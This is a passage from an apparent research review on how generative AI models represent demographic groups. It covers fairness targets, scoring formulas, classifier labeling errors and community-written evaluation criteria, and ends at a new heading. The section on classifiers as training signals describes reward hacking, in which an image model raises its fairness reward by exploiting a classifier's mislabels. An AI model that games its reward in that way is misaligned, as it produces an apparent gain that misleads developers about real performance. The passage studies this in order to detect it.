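The case for matching the workforce is strongest when people will treat the outputs as information. For example, design teams use language models to write personas, invented profiles of the people they expect to serve. A team that asks for a thousand personas of engineers wants to learn from them who engineers are.

Models work poorly for such a team. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 1.5 million personas from four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, with US labor statistics for 41 occupations. The models tended to assign one gender to each occupation. In the typical occupation, two of the four gave every persona the same gender. In 16% of cases, the majority gender was the opposite of the real one. For instance, 78% of Gemini's engineers were women, compared with 15% in the workforce. Black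 workers were on average 9 percentage points below their real share, which left them almost entirely absent from many occupations.

Generated personas can hide real inequalities, such as the pay gap. In the occupations with usable data, men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women. Three of the four models typically gave men and women the same salary, so a researcher who relied on their personas would find no pay gap. Evenly balanced pictures of executives could mislead similarly by suggesting that the barriers to these jobs have gone.

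Aiming for accuracy still requires choosing which statistic to match. Women are 33.0% of US chief executives in the labor statistics but about 10% of Fortune 500 chief executives. Van der Linden and colleagues also had to leave out nonbinary people and combinations such as Black women, because the official tables do not report them. They treat workforce data as a description and warn that outputs matching it can make existing inequities look natural.

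Few people want generated images to match real demographics in every case. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that looks up demographic statistics for occupations and uses them as targets when the user wants that. For "a person suspected of a crime", they assign equal shares to six skin types instead of using arrest records because, they argue, those records reflect factors such as policing patterns. That seems right, but hiring patterns shape labor statistics in much the same way. Using statistics for doctors but not for suspects therefore requires a further principle, perhaps about the harm a picture can do, and that principle would then determine the target.

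Choosing a target is easier for historical requests, such as one for a medieval British king (Prindle Institute, 2024), because there is a record to follow. Zheng and colleagues would also allow a historical target here, since the purpose is clear from the request.

### Correcting past exclusion

Depicting the workforce as it is today may help keep it that way. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) argues that AI depictions affect what people can imagine becoming, and that this can do harm even when the depictions respect every group's equal standing. Van der Linden and colleagues cite related research finding that people who do not see themselves in a profession are less likely to think it attainable, and that role models who defy a stereotype raise motivation. If so, matching today's workforce discourages some of the people who would change it, and showing a higher proportion of women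 among executives than exists today could be justified for a time.

It is hard to say how many more generated CEOs should be women. The Prindle Institute suggests that a significant portion should be, regardless of past statistics, but doesn't give a number. Zheng and colleagues give one way to set it. Their method multiplies each group's population share by a weight, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If women are 49.8% of the population, giving them a weight of 2 and men a weight of 1 makes the target for women 66%. The model that made 77% of its chief executives women would be on target only if the weight for women were about 3.4.

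Someone has to justify that weight, decide which groups receive one, and decide whose shares fall as a result. Small size is a poor guide to which groups should receive one, because a national minority may be a regional majority and a large group may still face exclusion. Evidence about harm or the judgment of the people affected could help, though neither translates directly into a number.

A high share of women also doesn't show that a model is correcting anything. In a separate run of open prompts for nurses, engineers and CEOs in four places, Zheng and colleagues found that the share of characters who were women ranged from 57% (Qwen3.7-Max) to 99% (Claude Sonnet 5). A model that makes almost every character a woman, including the nurses, is not compensating for women's exclusion from particular jobs.

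### The user's choice, or no target

Nizam and Davis would let users choose the target. Their system accepts equal shares, published statistics or a custom mix, and rewrites the prompt to match. This approach is appealing because users know what the pictures are for. A history teacher and a recruiter may both ask for engineers and reasonably want different groups of people. Declaring the target also lets others see it and object.

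However, a user who writes an open prompt has not chosen. Unless the system requires users to choose, most of its outputs will follow a default, which someone has to set. The choice also affects other people who see the images or belong to the groups shown. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that someone could use their system to exclude a group. In a stress test, they set targets that gave most or all of the images to a single group, though they did not present these targets as fair.

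The remaining option, having no target, is a serious position. Invented people have no correct demographics, the categories are disputed, and Zheng and colleagues themselves hold that an evaluator who cannot defend a way of dividing the shares should not produce shares at all. An auditor without a target can still report that a model gave every nurse the same gender or never mentioned a particular religion.

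Setting no target is harder to sustain as a policy for developers. A model has group shares whether or not anyone chose them, and leaving them alone means accepting whatever the corpus and the raters produced. Training for the greatest possible variety across a list of categories also sets a target, because it means training for equal shares, which depend on how the list divides people.

### What users say they want

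Until recently, researchers had little systematic evidence of users' views on these targets. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, ran an experiment with 719 people in the United States, a sample representative in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first answered 15 questions such as "How many out of 10 firefighters are men?" Six concerned the categories under study, and the other nine were meant to disguise the study's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images of people from one category. Each image showed ten people, with anywhere from zero to ten women, and participants indicated which mix was appropriate.

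In all six categories, the average answer was closer to what participants believed about the world than to an even split. Overall, 26% chose exactly the share they had earlier estimated to be real. Only 5% chose equal numbers when their own estimate was unequal, and 12% wanted the real minority to be the majority. 14% wanted to see only the typical gender, even though they knew the category was mixed. The pattern was similar among women and men, and among people with low and high scores on a scale of sexist attitudes.

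The results for individual categories vary more than the title suggests. The table shows how the share participants wanted for the majority gender compared with the share they believed it had. The rows add up to less than 100% mainly because Richter and colleagues left out people who saw no majority or named the wrong one.

| Category | Same as believed | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 18% | 64% | 12% |
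| Firefighter | 32% | 28% | 37% |
| Nurse | 26% | 50% | 18% |
| "Kindergartner" | 30% | 32% | 33% |
| Terrorist | 24% | 39% | 32% |
| Thief | 26% | 30% | 31% |

Richter and colleagues point out that many of the mismatches were by only one person in ten, and that some participants had probably forgotten their earlier answer. But forgetting should produce errors in both directions, and for CEOs, the occupation that dominates this debate, most participants wanted pictures somewhat more balanced than they believed the occupation to be. On average, they believed that 80% of CEOs are men but wanted pictures with about 66% men and 34% women, which is still well short of parity.

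The experiment gives developers a good reason not to assume that the public expects equal shares. It also supports Richter and colleagues' advice that a company departing from users' expectations should say so and explain the values behind its choice. Otherwise, a target's popularity is a weak reason to choose it. The study covered one attribute in one country, and participants chose among images of ten people without first hearing arguments for the different standards. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that users' preferences cannot settle what is ethically appropriate, since most users can be content with pictures that harm a minority.

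Matching what people believe about the workforce is also a different target from matching the labor statistics. Participants estimated that 20% of CEOs were women, compared with 33.0% in the labor statistics, so a developer who wanted to follow users would have to decide whether to match their beliefs or correct them. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with financial managers suggests that pictures may influence those beliefs. If such effects last, a model that matches its users' beliefs will partly reproduce the effects of images from earlier models.

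## Measuring group shares: formulas, categories and labeling errors

A target such as "half of the engineers should be women" sets the percentage of outputs that should show each group. To train a model toward it, a developer needs a formula that expresses how close the outputs are to those percentages as a single number, and a way to label which group each output shows. The choice of formula and errors in the labels can both change the result.

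### Scoring the distance from a target

For a target of equal shares, many researchers use the Fairness Score. If the list has D groups and p_d is the share of outputs that show group d, the score is

F = 1 − Σ |p_d − 1/D| / (2(1 − 1/D)).

The sum is the total of each group's distance from an equal share. The denominator is the largest value the sum can take, which occurs when every output shows the same group. F therefore runs from 0 (one group only) to 1 (equal shares), as Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025) explain in *FairImagen*. With two genders, the denominator is 1. The 1,000 engineers from the earlier example are 80% men and 20% women, so the sum is 0.3 + 0.3 and F is 0.4. The nurses, at 10% men and 90% women, score 0.2.

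F cannot score any target other than equal shares. *FairGen* (2024) instead uses the ordinary straight-line distance between the output shares and a chosen target, and tests a target of 20% men and 80% women as well as an equal split. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also accepts any target. For output shares p, a target t and their average m, it is

JS(p, t) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(t ‖ m).

Unlike the KL divergence, this measure stays finite when a group is missing from the outputs, because m includes every group that appears in either distribution. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1, like the AP-Bench scores of Zheng and colleagues. The engineers score 0.073 against an equal split and 0 against a target of 20% women. A small value can indicate a large skew, since even a model that showed only men would score 0.31 against an equal split.

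In *HoloFair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that linear scores like F treat the disappearance of a group much like an ordinary imbalance. They prefer normalized entropy, −Σ p_d log p_d divided by log D, which falls more and more steeply as a share approaches zero. With five groups, for example, F is 0.75 both when one group has 40% of the outputs and the others have 15% each, and when one group never appears and the others have 25% each. Entropy separates these cases, at 0.93 and 0.86, but 0.86 still looks like a good result for a model that never shows one of the five groups. A developer who wants to prevent erasure should also look at the smallest share.

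Label counts are also hard to use in gradient-based training, because a count changes only when a picture switches from one label to another. *FairGen* instead averages the classifier's probabilities, which change smoothly. However, 100 androgynous faces would then score as perfectly balanced if the classifier gave each a 50% probability of showing a woman.

### The trap in pooling

Most evaluations use many prompts, and the result depends on whether the researcher scores each prompt separately or combines all the outputs first.

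| Outputs | Women | F | JS divergence from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 20% | 0.4 | 0.073 |
| Nurses | 90% | 0.2 | 0.147 |
| Both together | 55% | 0.9 | 0.002 |

The two occupations score 0.9 when pooled, although each is stereotyped. Their separate scores average 0.3. The pooled score ignores association skew, so training a model on it would do little to correct the stereotypes.

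The same thing happens with real models. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) gave the image generator FLUX.1-dev 200 occupation prompts and made 16 pictures for each. Overall, 65% of the people were men, for an F of about 0.7. If the chance of a man had been 65% for every occupation, about one prompt in 1,000 would have produced only one gender. In fact, only 52% of the prompts produced both genders.

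*Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) studies programs that turn low-resolution photographs into sharp ones. It distinguishes between matching the right shares overall and matching them for each input. But for inputs too coarse to reveal a person's race, its measure averages the outputs over all such inputs before comparing them with equal shares. A program that always gave the same blurred face the same race could therefore pass, as long as the races balanced out across faces.

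An average of separate scores can also hide a few prompts with very stereotyped results. For HoloFair, Chen and colleagues therefore report the 10th percentile, a score that about nine-tenths of the prompts exceed. They tested eight image models on neutral prompts about "a person" and on prompts with loaded descriptions such as "aggressive", "poor" and "professional". Their score is the cube root of the product of the entropies for gender, age and race, so it is zero if all the images fall into a single group on any of the three. Stable Diffusion XL had the highest score on neutral prompts, 0.82, but its 10th percentile on loaded prompts was only 0.29. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.69 and 0.67 on the same two measures. When the researchers combined the measures, Stable Diffusion XL fell from first place to seventh.

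### Combinations of groups and small samples

Scoring one attribute at a time has a similar weakness. A set of 50 White men and 50 Black women is balanced by gender and by these two races, but it contains no Black men and no White women. Across the four combinations, F is 0.33.

Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, propose a measure that looks for such gaps. They compare the generated pictures with a reference set that represents the target, such as a balanced collection of photographs or a sample drawn to match a census. The measure, MPR, is

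MPR = max over c of | average of c in the generated set − average of c in the reference set |.

Here c is a rule that turns a picture's group labels into a number, for example +1 for Black women and −1 for everyone else. The maximum comes from the rule on which the two sets differ most. When the rules are decision trees, a tree's depth limits how many labels it can combine. The set of White men and Black women, compared with equal shares of all four combinations, has an MPR of 0 for rules that use one label and 1 for rules that use two.

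The labels used in the rule that best separates a model's pictures from the reference set show which groups account for the difference. For "terrorist", the rule for Stable Diffusion XL used the labels male, Indian and Middle Eastern. Jung and colleagues also applied MPR to methods designed to correct gender alone. Across seven occupations, one of these methods, FairDiffusion, reduced the MPR for gender by 77%, but the MPR for gender, age and race together by only 30%.

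Measuring finer combinations of attributes requires a larger sample. Jung and colleagues calculate that 27 attributes can produce more than 7 billion combinations, and measuring them all would take about as many pictures as there are people in the world. Shallower trees combine fewer labels and need far fewer pictures (most of the team's experiments used 1,000 per prompt), but they miss any skew that appears only when more labels are combined.

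Small samples also distort the scores themselves. Suppose a generator chose every category with equal probability. With 16 pictures per prompt, chance alone would give these results:

| Categories | Average F per prompt | Prompts whose pictures include every category |
|---|---|---|
| 2 genders | 0.80 | nearly 100% |
| 5 racial categories | 0.75 | 86% |
| 10 combinations of the two | 0.66 | 7% |

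A model with a per-prompt score of 0.75 on five racial categories may therefore already be on target. Pooling across prompts reduces this error but hides differences between prompts.

Laszkiewicz and colleagues chose one of their measures, D Σ (p_d − 1/D)², because multiplying it by the number of pictures gives the statistic for Pearson's chi-squared test of significance. For the engineers, the measure is 0.36. If eight of ten pictures show men, the statistic is 3.6, just below the usual threshold of 3.84, so the pictures are weak evidence that the generator is skewed. If 80 of 100 pictures show men, the statistic is 36, which is very strong evidence of skew.

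### How labeling errors distort a share

Image studies rely on a classifier to assign perceived gender and race, and its mistakes enter every score.

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of women and 95% of men correctly. Given 1,000 engineers of whom 200 are women, it correctly labels 190 of the women. It also labels 40 of the 800 men as women, so the estimated share of women is 23% instead of 20%, and F rises from 0.40 to 0.46. In general, if p is the true share of women, a the classifier's accuracy on women and b its accuracy on men, the expected estimate is

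p̂ = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b).

When a classifier is equally accurate for women and men, its errors pull every estimate toward an even split and make a skewed model look fairer than it is. Unequal accuracies also shift the point at which the model appears balanced. If a classifier missed 10% of women and never mislabeled a man, a developer who trained a model until the classifier reported 50% women would get a model that produces 55.6% women.

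Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, measured how far automatic classifiers misestimate group shares in generated pictures. They paid people to label about 9,000 pictures from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, then compared these labels with the classifiers' results. Women made up 64.2% of the people in the pictures from StyleGAN2, one of the face generators. A classifier with an average accuracy of 97% put the share at about 61%, a relative error of 4.98%. A weaker classifier, with 86% accuracy, put it at 53.2%, which would make a clearly skewed generator look almost balanced.

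Their correction solves the formula for p:

p = (p̂ − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1).

In the engineer example, the correction gives (0.23 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 20%. On the StyleGAN2 pictures, it reduced the better classifier's error from 4.98% to 0.62% and brought the weaker classifier's estimate to 63.6%.

Teo and colleagues point out that some earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, less than the smallest error they found for the same kind of generator. This casts doubt on those results, though less than the comparison suggests. If the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes on two generators, the one that produces more women will still have the higher estimated share of women in a large enough sample. But the classifier's errors may shift the estimate for an even split away from 50%, so the order can reverse when the generators are ranked by how close they are to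 an even split.

The correction requires accurate values for a and b. Teo and colleagues measured these values on real photographs and found that they also worked well for generated images. They studied only binary attributes and treated the human labels as correct.

### When people disagree about the label

For race, it is much less clear what a correct label would be. To check their annotations of LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues asked two people to label 648 pictures. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labelers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On race or ethnicity, kappa averaged 0.638 between a person and the classifier and 0.654 between the two people. If all the categories were equally common, a kappa of 0.65 would mean agreement on about 70% of the pictures.

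The classifier thus agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, so there is little room to improve it by this standard. Disagreements between people involved the same groups as their disagreements with the classifier, especially White, Latino and Middle Eastern people, and East and Southeast Asian people. Agreement might be even lower on a random sample, because the researchers chose the pictures to cover every category the classifier had assigned.

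When the classifier and the annotators both labeled a person as male or female, they always agreed. They disagreed where the classifier assigned a gender and the annotators chose "unclear" or "mixed". In some of these cases, most of the person was hidden and the classifier had relied on clothing.

Researchers often deal with unreliable racial categories by merging or dropping them. For HoloFair, Chen and colleagues combined Middle Eastern and Latino people into "Others" because annotators and classifiers had the most trouble with these two groups. Their equal target gives the combined group a fifth of the pictures, so a model could meet the target without showing any Middle Eastern people. Onoda and colleagues kept Latino as a category and left out Middle Eastern. Both studies report scores for five racial categories, but the scores measure different things because the categories differ.

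### When the classifier is also the training signal

Labeling errors become more serious when a developer trains a model to score better with the classifier. The training also favors outputs that score well only because the classifier mislabels them. Teo and colleagues' correction may then fail, because the error rates measured before training may no longer apply to the pictures the model makes afterward.

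Onoda and colleagues used CLIP to label race in their training reward, and tested CLIP on 500 faces labeled White in the FairFace dataset. CLIP labeled 212 of them Latino. A model rewarded for showing more Latino people could therefore raise its score by making faces that FairFace would label White.

Such a failure cannot be detected if the same classifier also does the final measurement. Chen and colleagues trained an image model with a reward based on the HoloFair classifiers and found that their fairness measure rose along with the reward. They concluded that they had avoided reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. But both numbers came from the same classifiers, so both could have risen even if the model had been exploiting the classifiers' mistakes.

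A better test uses evaluators that played no part in training. Besides CLIP, Onoda and colleagues used a vision-language model, which answered yes-or-no questions about each picture, and a classifier trained on FairFace. Their scores differed even before training. For the same pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, F for race was 0.42 with CLIP, 0.29 with the vision-language model and 0.49 with the FairFace classifier. Scores from different evaluators are therefore not comparable, and a claim of improvement is more convincing when all three scores rise.

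One of their experiments shows why the separate evaluators are useful. When they increased the number of pictures that their training method compares at once from 5 to 13, the CLIP score rose from 0.66 to 0.70, but the other two scores fell from 0.64 to 0.63 and from 0.77 to 0.76. These were single training runs and the differences are small, but a developer with only the CLIP score would have kept increasing the number of pictures.

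Separate evaluators can still make the same errors, particularly if they were trained on similar pictures or use the same categories. Onoda and colleagues also recalculated F using only the pictures on which all three evaluators agreed. This removes disputed labels, but it also discards most of the pictures that the FairFace classifier labeled Indian or Latino. The evaluators agreed on only 14% to 26% of these, compared with 53% to 80% of those it labeled White, Black or Asian. The check is therefore weakest for two of the groups whose shares are hardest to measure. Onoda and colleagues leave evaluation by people to future work.

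## What group shares leave out: quality, portrayal and missing categories

A model can meet its target for group shares and still fail on quality, portrayal and people outside the listed categories. Researchers have a workable training objective for quality, but portrayal and missing groups are much harder to put into a formula.

### Equal shares, unequal quality

*Equalized Generative Treatment* proposes that a model should fit every group's data about equally well. The definition uses f-divergences, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence. Each has the form

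D_f(p ‖ q) = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)),

where p is the data distribution, q is the model's, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. A further term covers anything in the data that the model never produces. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence, and other choices weight the same errors differently. Let p_a be the distribution of the data for group a alone, such as the corpus pictures of women, and q_a the distribution of the model's outputs for that group. The model satisfies the condition to within δ if

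|D_f(p_a ‖ q_a) − D_f(p_b ‖ q_b)| ≤ δ

for every pair of groups a and b.

A model can match the data's group shares and still represent one group much less accurately than another. When the shares match, the model's overall divergence from the data is the average of the group divergences, weighted by share, so a low divergence for one group can offset a high one for another. In one of the paper's examples, two groups of equal size have divergences of 0.02 and 1.98, which give an overall divergence of 1. The paper's general proof covers any f-divergence and any number of groups.

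The researchers also illustrated the problem by damaging generated faces. They made two sets, both with the right shares of men and women. In one they damaged all the pictures slightly, and in the other they added heavy noise to the men's pictures and duplicated many of them. The two sets scored about equally well overall. Precision, the fraction of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones, was 79% for the first set and 77% for the second. Recall, the fraction of real pictures that fall within the range of generated ones, was 60% for both. But in the second set, recall was 91% for women and under 2% for men.

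Undamaged models have smaller gaps of the same kind. The researchers had language models write short Wikipedia-style biographies. About 75% of the real biographies in their dataset describe men. For LLaMA 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, precision was 53% for men and 78% for women, while recall was 87% for men and 72% for women. The generated biographies of women resembled real ones more closely than those of men did, but covered less of the variety in real ones.

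### Training for the group that is doing worst

To close such gaps, the researchers train the model to minimize the largest group divergence. At each step, the software calculates a loss for each group, averages it over recent steps so that one unusual batch has little effect, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss for whichever group has the highest average. For image models, it picks the group with the highest loss separately at each noise level.

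The paper also shows that requiring a model to fit both groups equally well can make its overall fit worse. Suppose the lowest divergence a certain type of model could reach for each group separately is 0.1 for men and 0.3 for women. If the groups have equal shares, a model that achieved both would have an overall divergence of 0.2. A model that must fit both groups equally well cannot get below 0.3, because it has to fit the men as badly as the women.

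Results for two versions of EDM, an image generator, show that the size of the trade-off varies in practice. The researchers trained both versions on face photographs and kept the shares of men and women the same as in the data.

| Version | Precision, men | Precision, women | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VP, before | 95.2% | 97.2% | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| VP, after | 96.8% | 96.7% | 86.6% | 86.4% |
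| VE, before | 95.9% | 98.0% | 87.8% | 83.4% |
| VE, after | 96.9% | 97.2% | 89.5% | 88.4% |

In the VE version, recall rose for both groups, and rose more for women. In the VP version, the recall gap almost vanished because recall fell by 5 points for men and only 1 point for women. Neither group's faces became more varied, so the smaller gap is hard to call a gain for women. Both versions also did worse on a standard measure of overall distance from real pictures.

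The method had less effect on text. For LLaMA, the precision gap shrank from 25 to 22 points and the recall gap from 15 to 13. The method gave the smallest combined gap on two of the four language models tested, while simpler methods did slightly better on the other two.

Equal treatment also cannot detect stereotypes, because it compares the outputs for each group with the corpus's own examples of that group. If the women construction workers in a corpus are mostly toys and nostalgic historical figures, as in Mitchell and colleagues' example, a model that reproduces them perfectly has a divergence of zero. The objective makes sense once a developer has good pictures of every group, but the developer needs some other standard for choosing them.

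### Present but stereotyped

Language models now write about women more often than men, but they still match gender to occupation in stereotyped ways. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women typically made up 65% to more than 80% of the characters. In 35 occupations, at least 80% of the characters were women, while men reached that level in only five.

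The researchers then ranked the occupations by their share of men and compared the ranking with two others, one from US labor statistics and one from a 2003 survey of how masculine people thought each job was. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. All ten models' rankings agreed more with the survey than with the labor statistics, by 0.03 to 0.12. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.57 with the survey and 0.54 with the labor statistics. The difference is modest, but it shows that adding women across occupations can leave the stereotyped order of jobs in place.

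This stereotype is still visible in the group shares, so a developer who set a target for each occupation could find and correct it. A stereotype in how characters behave would remain even if those targets were met. Chen and colleagues cite Wan and colleagues' earlier finding that ChatGPT's recommendation letters more often described women as kind and great to work with, and men as experts and standouts. A set of letters split evenly between men and women could show the same pattern.

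Pictures of disabled people show the difference between portrayal and shares more clearly, because the prompt itself names the group. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), nearly 100% of the images for "a person with a disability" included a wheelchair. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) tested 17 newer and older models with 352 prompts, such as "Photo of a disabled person reading a book", and collected 119,680 images. Software sorted the images into ten clusters by visual similarity. Two clusters consisted largely of elderly people in wheelchairs, with men in parks, museums and other public places and women mostly at home or in cafes. Between 81% and 90% of the images in these clusters came from prompts that said "disabled" or "mobility impaired". Older White women appeared 11 times as often when the prompt said "disabled" as when it mentioned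 no disability.

The wheelchair clusters were also the least varied, yet they had the highest CLIPScores (0.24 and 0.22, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the other eight clusters). CLIPScore is a common automatic measure of how well a picture matches a prompt. Part of the difference is unavoidable, since a picture of a deaf person reading may show no sign of deafness. But a developer who used CLIPScore to choose training pictures, or as a reward, would favor stereotyped pictures.

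Lichtenberg and colleagues used automatic measures and did not ask disabled people to judge the images. Studies in which members of the depicted group judge the images find details that an outsider or a classifier would probably miss. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people with various disabilities assessed generated images. That study found that the images often made disabled people look sad or lonely, and sometimes showed their equipment more prominently than the people themselves.

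### What people asked for

For *Back to the Communities* (2025), Kiden, Peter and colleagues worked with 59 people from 19 countries. They first held workshops with 34 participants, then had people from eight countries judge 312 images from Google's Gemini meant to show their own country. The prompts covered subjects such as a person, a breakfast or a birthday party. For each country, a member of the research team and two or three others recorded whether each image was stereotypical and whether it was demeaning.

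Counting stereotypes is a poor way to measure harm. Evaluators marked nearly 75% of the images as stereotypical and about half of those as demeaning. Ugandan evaluators found 60% of their images demeaning, partly because the images showed poor, rural scenes even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One said that a Ugandan house in 2025 need not be a grass-thatched hut. Swiss evaluators considered all of their images stereotypical but none demeaning, since Switzerland promotes the same idealized picture of itself to tourists.

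Workshop participants asked for several changes that a target for group shares could not achieve. When a prompt doesn't specify a culture, they wanted a choice of pictures from different settings. For example, a request for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced bacon and eggs. When a model hasn't learned to depict something, such as the Somali flatbread canjeero, they wanted it to tell the user so instead of drawing a similar bread from another country. Some thought that models should refuse to depict small communities that have chosen to keep their culture out of training data. Participants also wanted communities to be involved both before and after a system is built.

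Kiden and colleagues planned to turn a long list of cultural elements, from hairstyles to greetings, into a standard test. They dropped the plan after participants, especially those with expertise in cultural studies, warned against a universal checklist. Participants often felt that an image was "off" but couldn't explain why, which makes the fault hard to write into a loss function.

### People outside the list

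A share objective can only count the groups on its list. Suppose a developer's classifier has two gender labels, and it labels 45 of 100 generated engineers as men, 45 as women and 10 as unclear. If the developer leaves out the unclear cases, as many studies do, the shares are 50% each and the Fairness Score is a perfect 1. If training then replaced those ten people with five more men and five more women, the score would still be 1. The objective doesn't penalize the model for no longer generating people who don't fit the labels. Both *Equalized Generative Treatment* and Chen and colleagues left ambiguous cases out of their gender counts.

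Adding a category helps only if a classifier can recognize the group from the output, and classifiers make mistakes even with common labels. A nonbinary person may look like anyone else. Lichtenberg and colleagues excluded cognitive and intellectual disabilities because they are less visible, although cognitive disabilities are the most common kind among US adults, at 13.8%. A developer who set a target for disabled people but counted only visible signs would steer the model toward adding more wheelchairs.

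The model also has to be able to depict the group. A participant from Myanmar in Kiden and colleagues' study wanted pictures related to the culture of the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority there. He had tried almost every AI platform with accurate descriptions, but the faces and objects were always wrong. Raising the target share for Rohingya people would only produce more wrong pictures.

### Letting communities write the criteria

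Many researchers therefore propose that the people depicted should define what makes a good picture. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tried this with 27 people: ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, and nine from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, two states in southern India. In hour-long workshops, participants discussed real and generated pictures of objects that mattered to them, such as a guide cane, a drum and a racing boat, and listed what a picture had to get right. The researchers turned their answers into short lists of yes-or-no criteria. For example, a guide cane must be long and straight with white sections, and must not look like a wooden walking stick.

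A member of the team then applied the criteria to 300 pictures from five image models. Forty percent of the guide cane pictures, 10% of the drum pictures and none of the boat pictures met every criterion. The criteria are also specific enough to identify particular errors. For example, nearly all the models left out the black circle on the drumhead, which gives the drum its tone.

Automating this step worked less well. When GPT-4o applied the same criteria, it agreed with the human on 78% to 88% of the pictures, but it approved 17% of the boats, all of which the human had rejected. It had particular trouble judging shapes and arrangements, such as whether a pattern of dots was valid braille. GPT-4o also could not replace the participants in writing the criteria. For a braille notetaker, a device for blind people, it required a display that gives visual feedback.

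These criteria cover objects. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) applies a similar idea to people, but trains a model on a community's judgments instead of writing them out as rules. The researchers worked with two Kenyan organizations, one for people with vision impairments and one for people of short stature, and a US organization for little people. Each organization collected 400 photographs, with descriptions, that showed its members as they wanted to be seen. The researchers used 100 of the descriptions as prompts for three image generators, and a representative of the relevant organization rated the results from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained a small vision-language model, Phi-4-Multimodal, to predict the ratings.

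The ratings reflect priorities that a checklist might get wrong. The representative of the Kenyan organization for people with vision impairments wanted pictures of learners alongside sighted classmates, using their devices with their hands correctly placed. A picture that showed this could earn a high rating even if the device was drawn imperfectly.

The researchers tested each scorer on pictures generated from new prompts and rated by the same representative. The table gives Kendall's tau between the automatic scores and the ratings. LLaVAScore, the strongest existing measure overall, uses a vision-language model to score how well a picture matches its prompt.

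| Organization | Community's own scorer | LLaVAScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Short stature, Kenya | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Little people, US | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The scorers did significantly better than the same model without the training, but their lead over LLaVAScore was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They were more clearly useful as filters. They let through 20% to 50% of the pictures that the representatives had rated 1 or 2, compared with 95% to 100% for the untrained model, and kept 69% to 90% of the pictures rated 4 or 5. The researchers suggest that such scorers could also select training data or serve as rewards, but did not train an image generator with them.

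### Does this scale, and does it settle disagreement?

Deciding what a community wants is slow, and is a bigger obstacle to scale than the number of ratings needed. The Kenyan organization for people with vision impairments began with a workshop of 16 people and consulted more than 50 others over three months. About 300 ratings were enough for each scorer, but one community supplied fewer and its scorer was unreliable. The researchers paid each organization for its time.

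A developer could afford this for many communities, but someone would have to choose which ones, and a community with no organization to represent it would be left out again. Communities also have reasons to hesitate. Participants in Kiden and colleagues' workshops feared that companies would extract their cultural data and leave them no control over it. *Terms of Care* (2026) describes three disability communities that addressed this concern by writing their own licenses for the images they had collected.

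Disagreement within communities is a harder problem. Kiden and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It averaged 0.53 among the Pakistani evaluators and 0.42 among the Irish, but 0.01 among the South Koreans and −0.06 among the Nigerians. These estimates are rough because the groups were so small, but the reasons for the disagreements are informative. The only Swiss German evaluator objected to Bavarian lederhosen in pictures of Swiss people, which the French-speaking Swiss did not notice. The only woman among the Nigerian evaluators, who was also the only one still living in Nigeria, thought a portrait was demeaning, but the two men liked it. The Pakistani and Irish groups consisted entirely of women of similar ages, so they may have agreed more only because the groups did not include the people who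 would have objected.

Participatory projects still have to decide how to handle such disputes. In Johnson and colleagues' workshops, participants disagreed about 33% of the images. The researchers kept the criteria that most people shared and left out highly contested ones, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. This gives a usable standard but ignores points on which a minority may feel strongly.

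*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* instead gives the decision to one person per community, who has the authority to speak for it after long consultation. Delegating a decision this way is reasonable and common. But the tests only show how well a scorer predicts that person's ratings, and nobody measured how many members would agree with them. One representative also rated some of the pictures again six months later, and agreement between the two rounds was only moderate, at 0.54 on a version of the kappa scale.

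Kiden and colleagues prefer to record the disagreement and discuss it. That preserves the most information, but it doesn't produce the single number that a reward or loss function needs. A developer who wants to train on a community's judgment has to drop the disputed points, appoint someone to decide them, or give different members' views explicit weights. With the last option, someone has to justify the weights, just as someone has to justify a target for group shares.

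Even a good scorer is an incomplete objective because it judges one picture at a time. A generator could get top scores from the Kenyan organization by producing the same well-equipped classroom for every prompt about a blind person. The researchers acknowledge that their scorers do not measure variety and that a full evaluation would need to.

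## Changing the training data: filtering, reweighting and balancing

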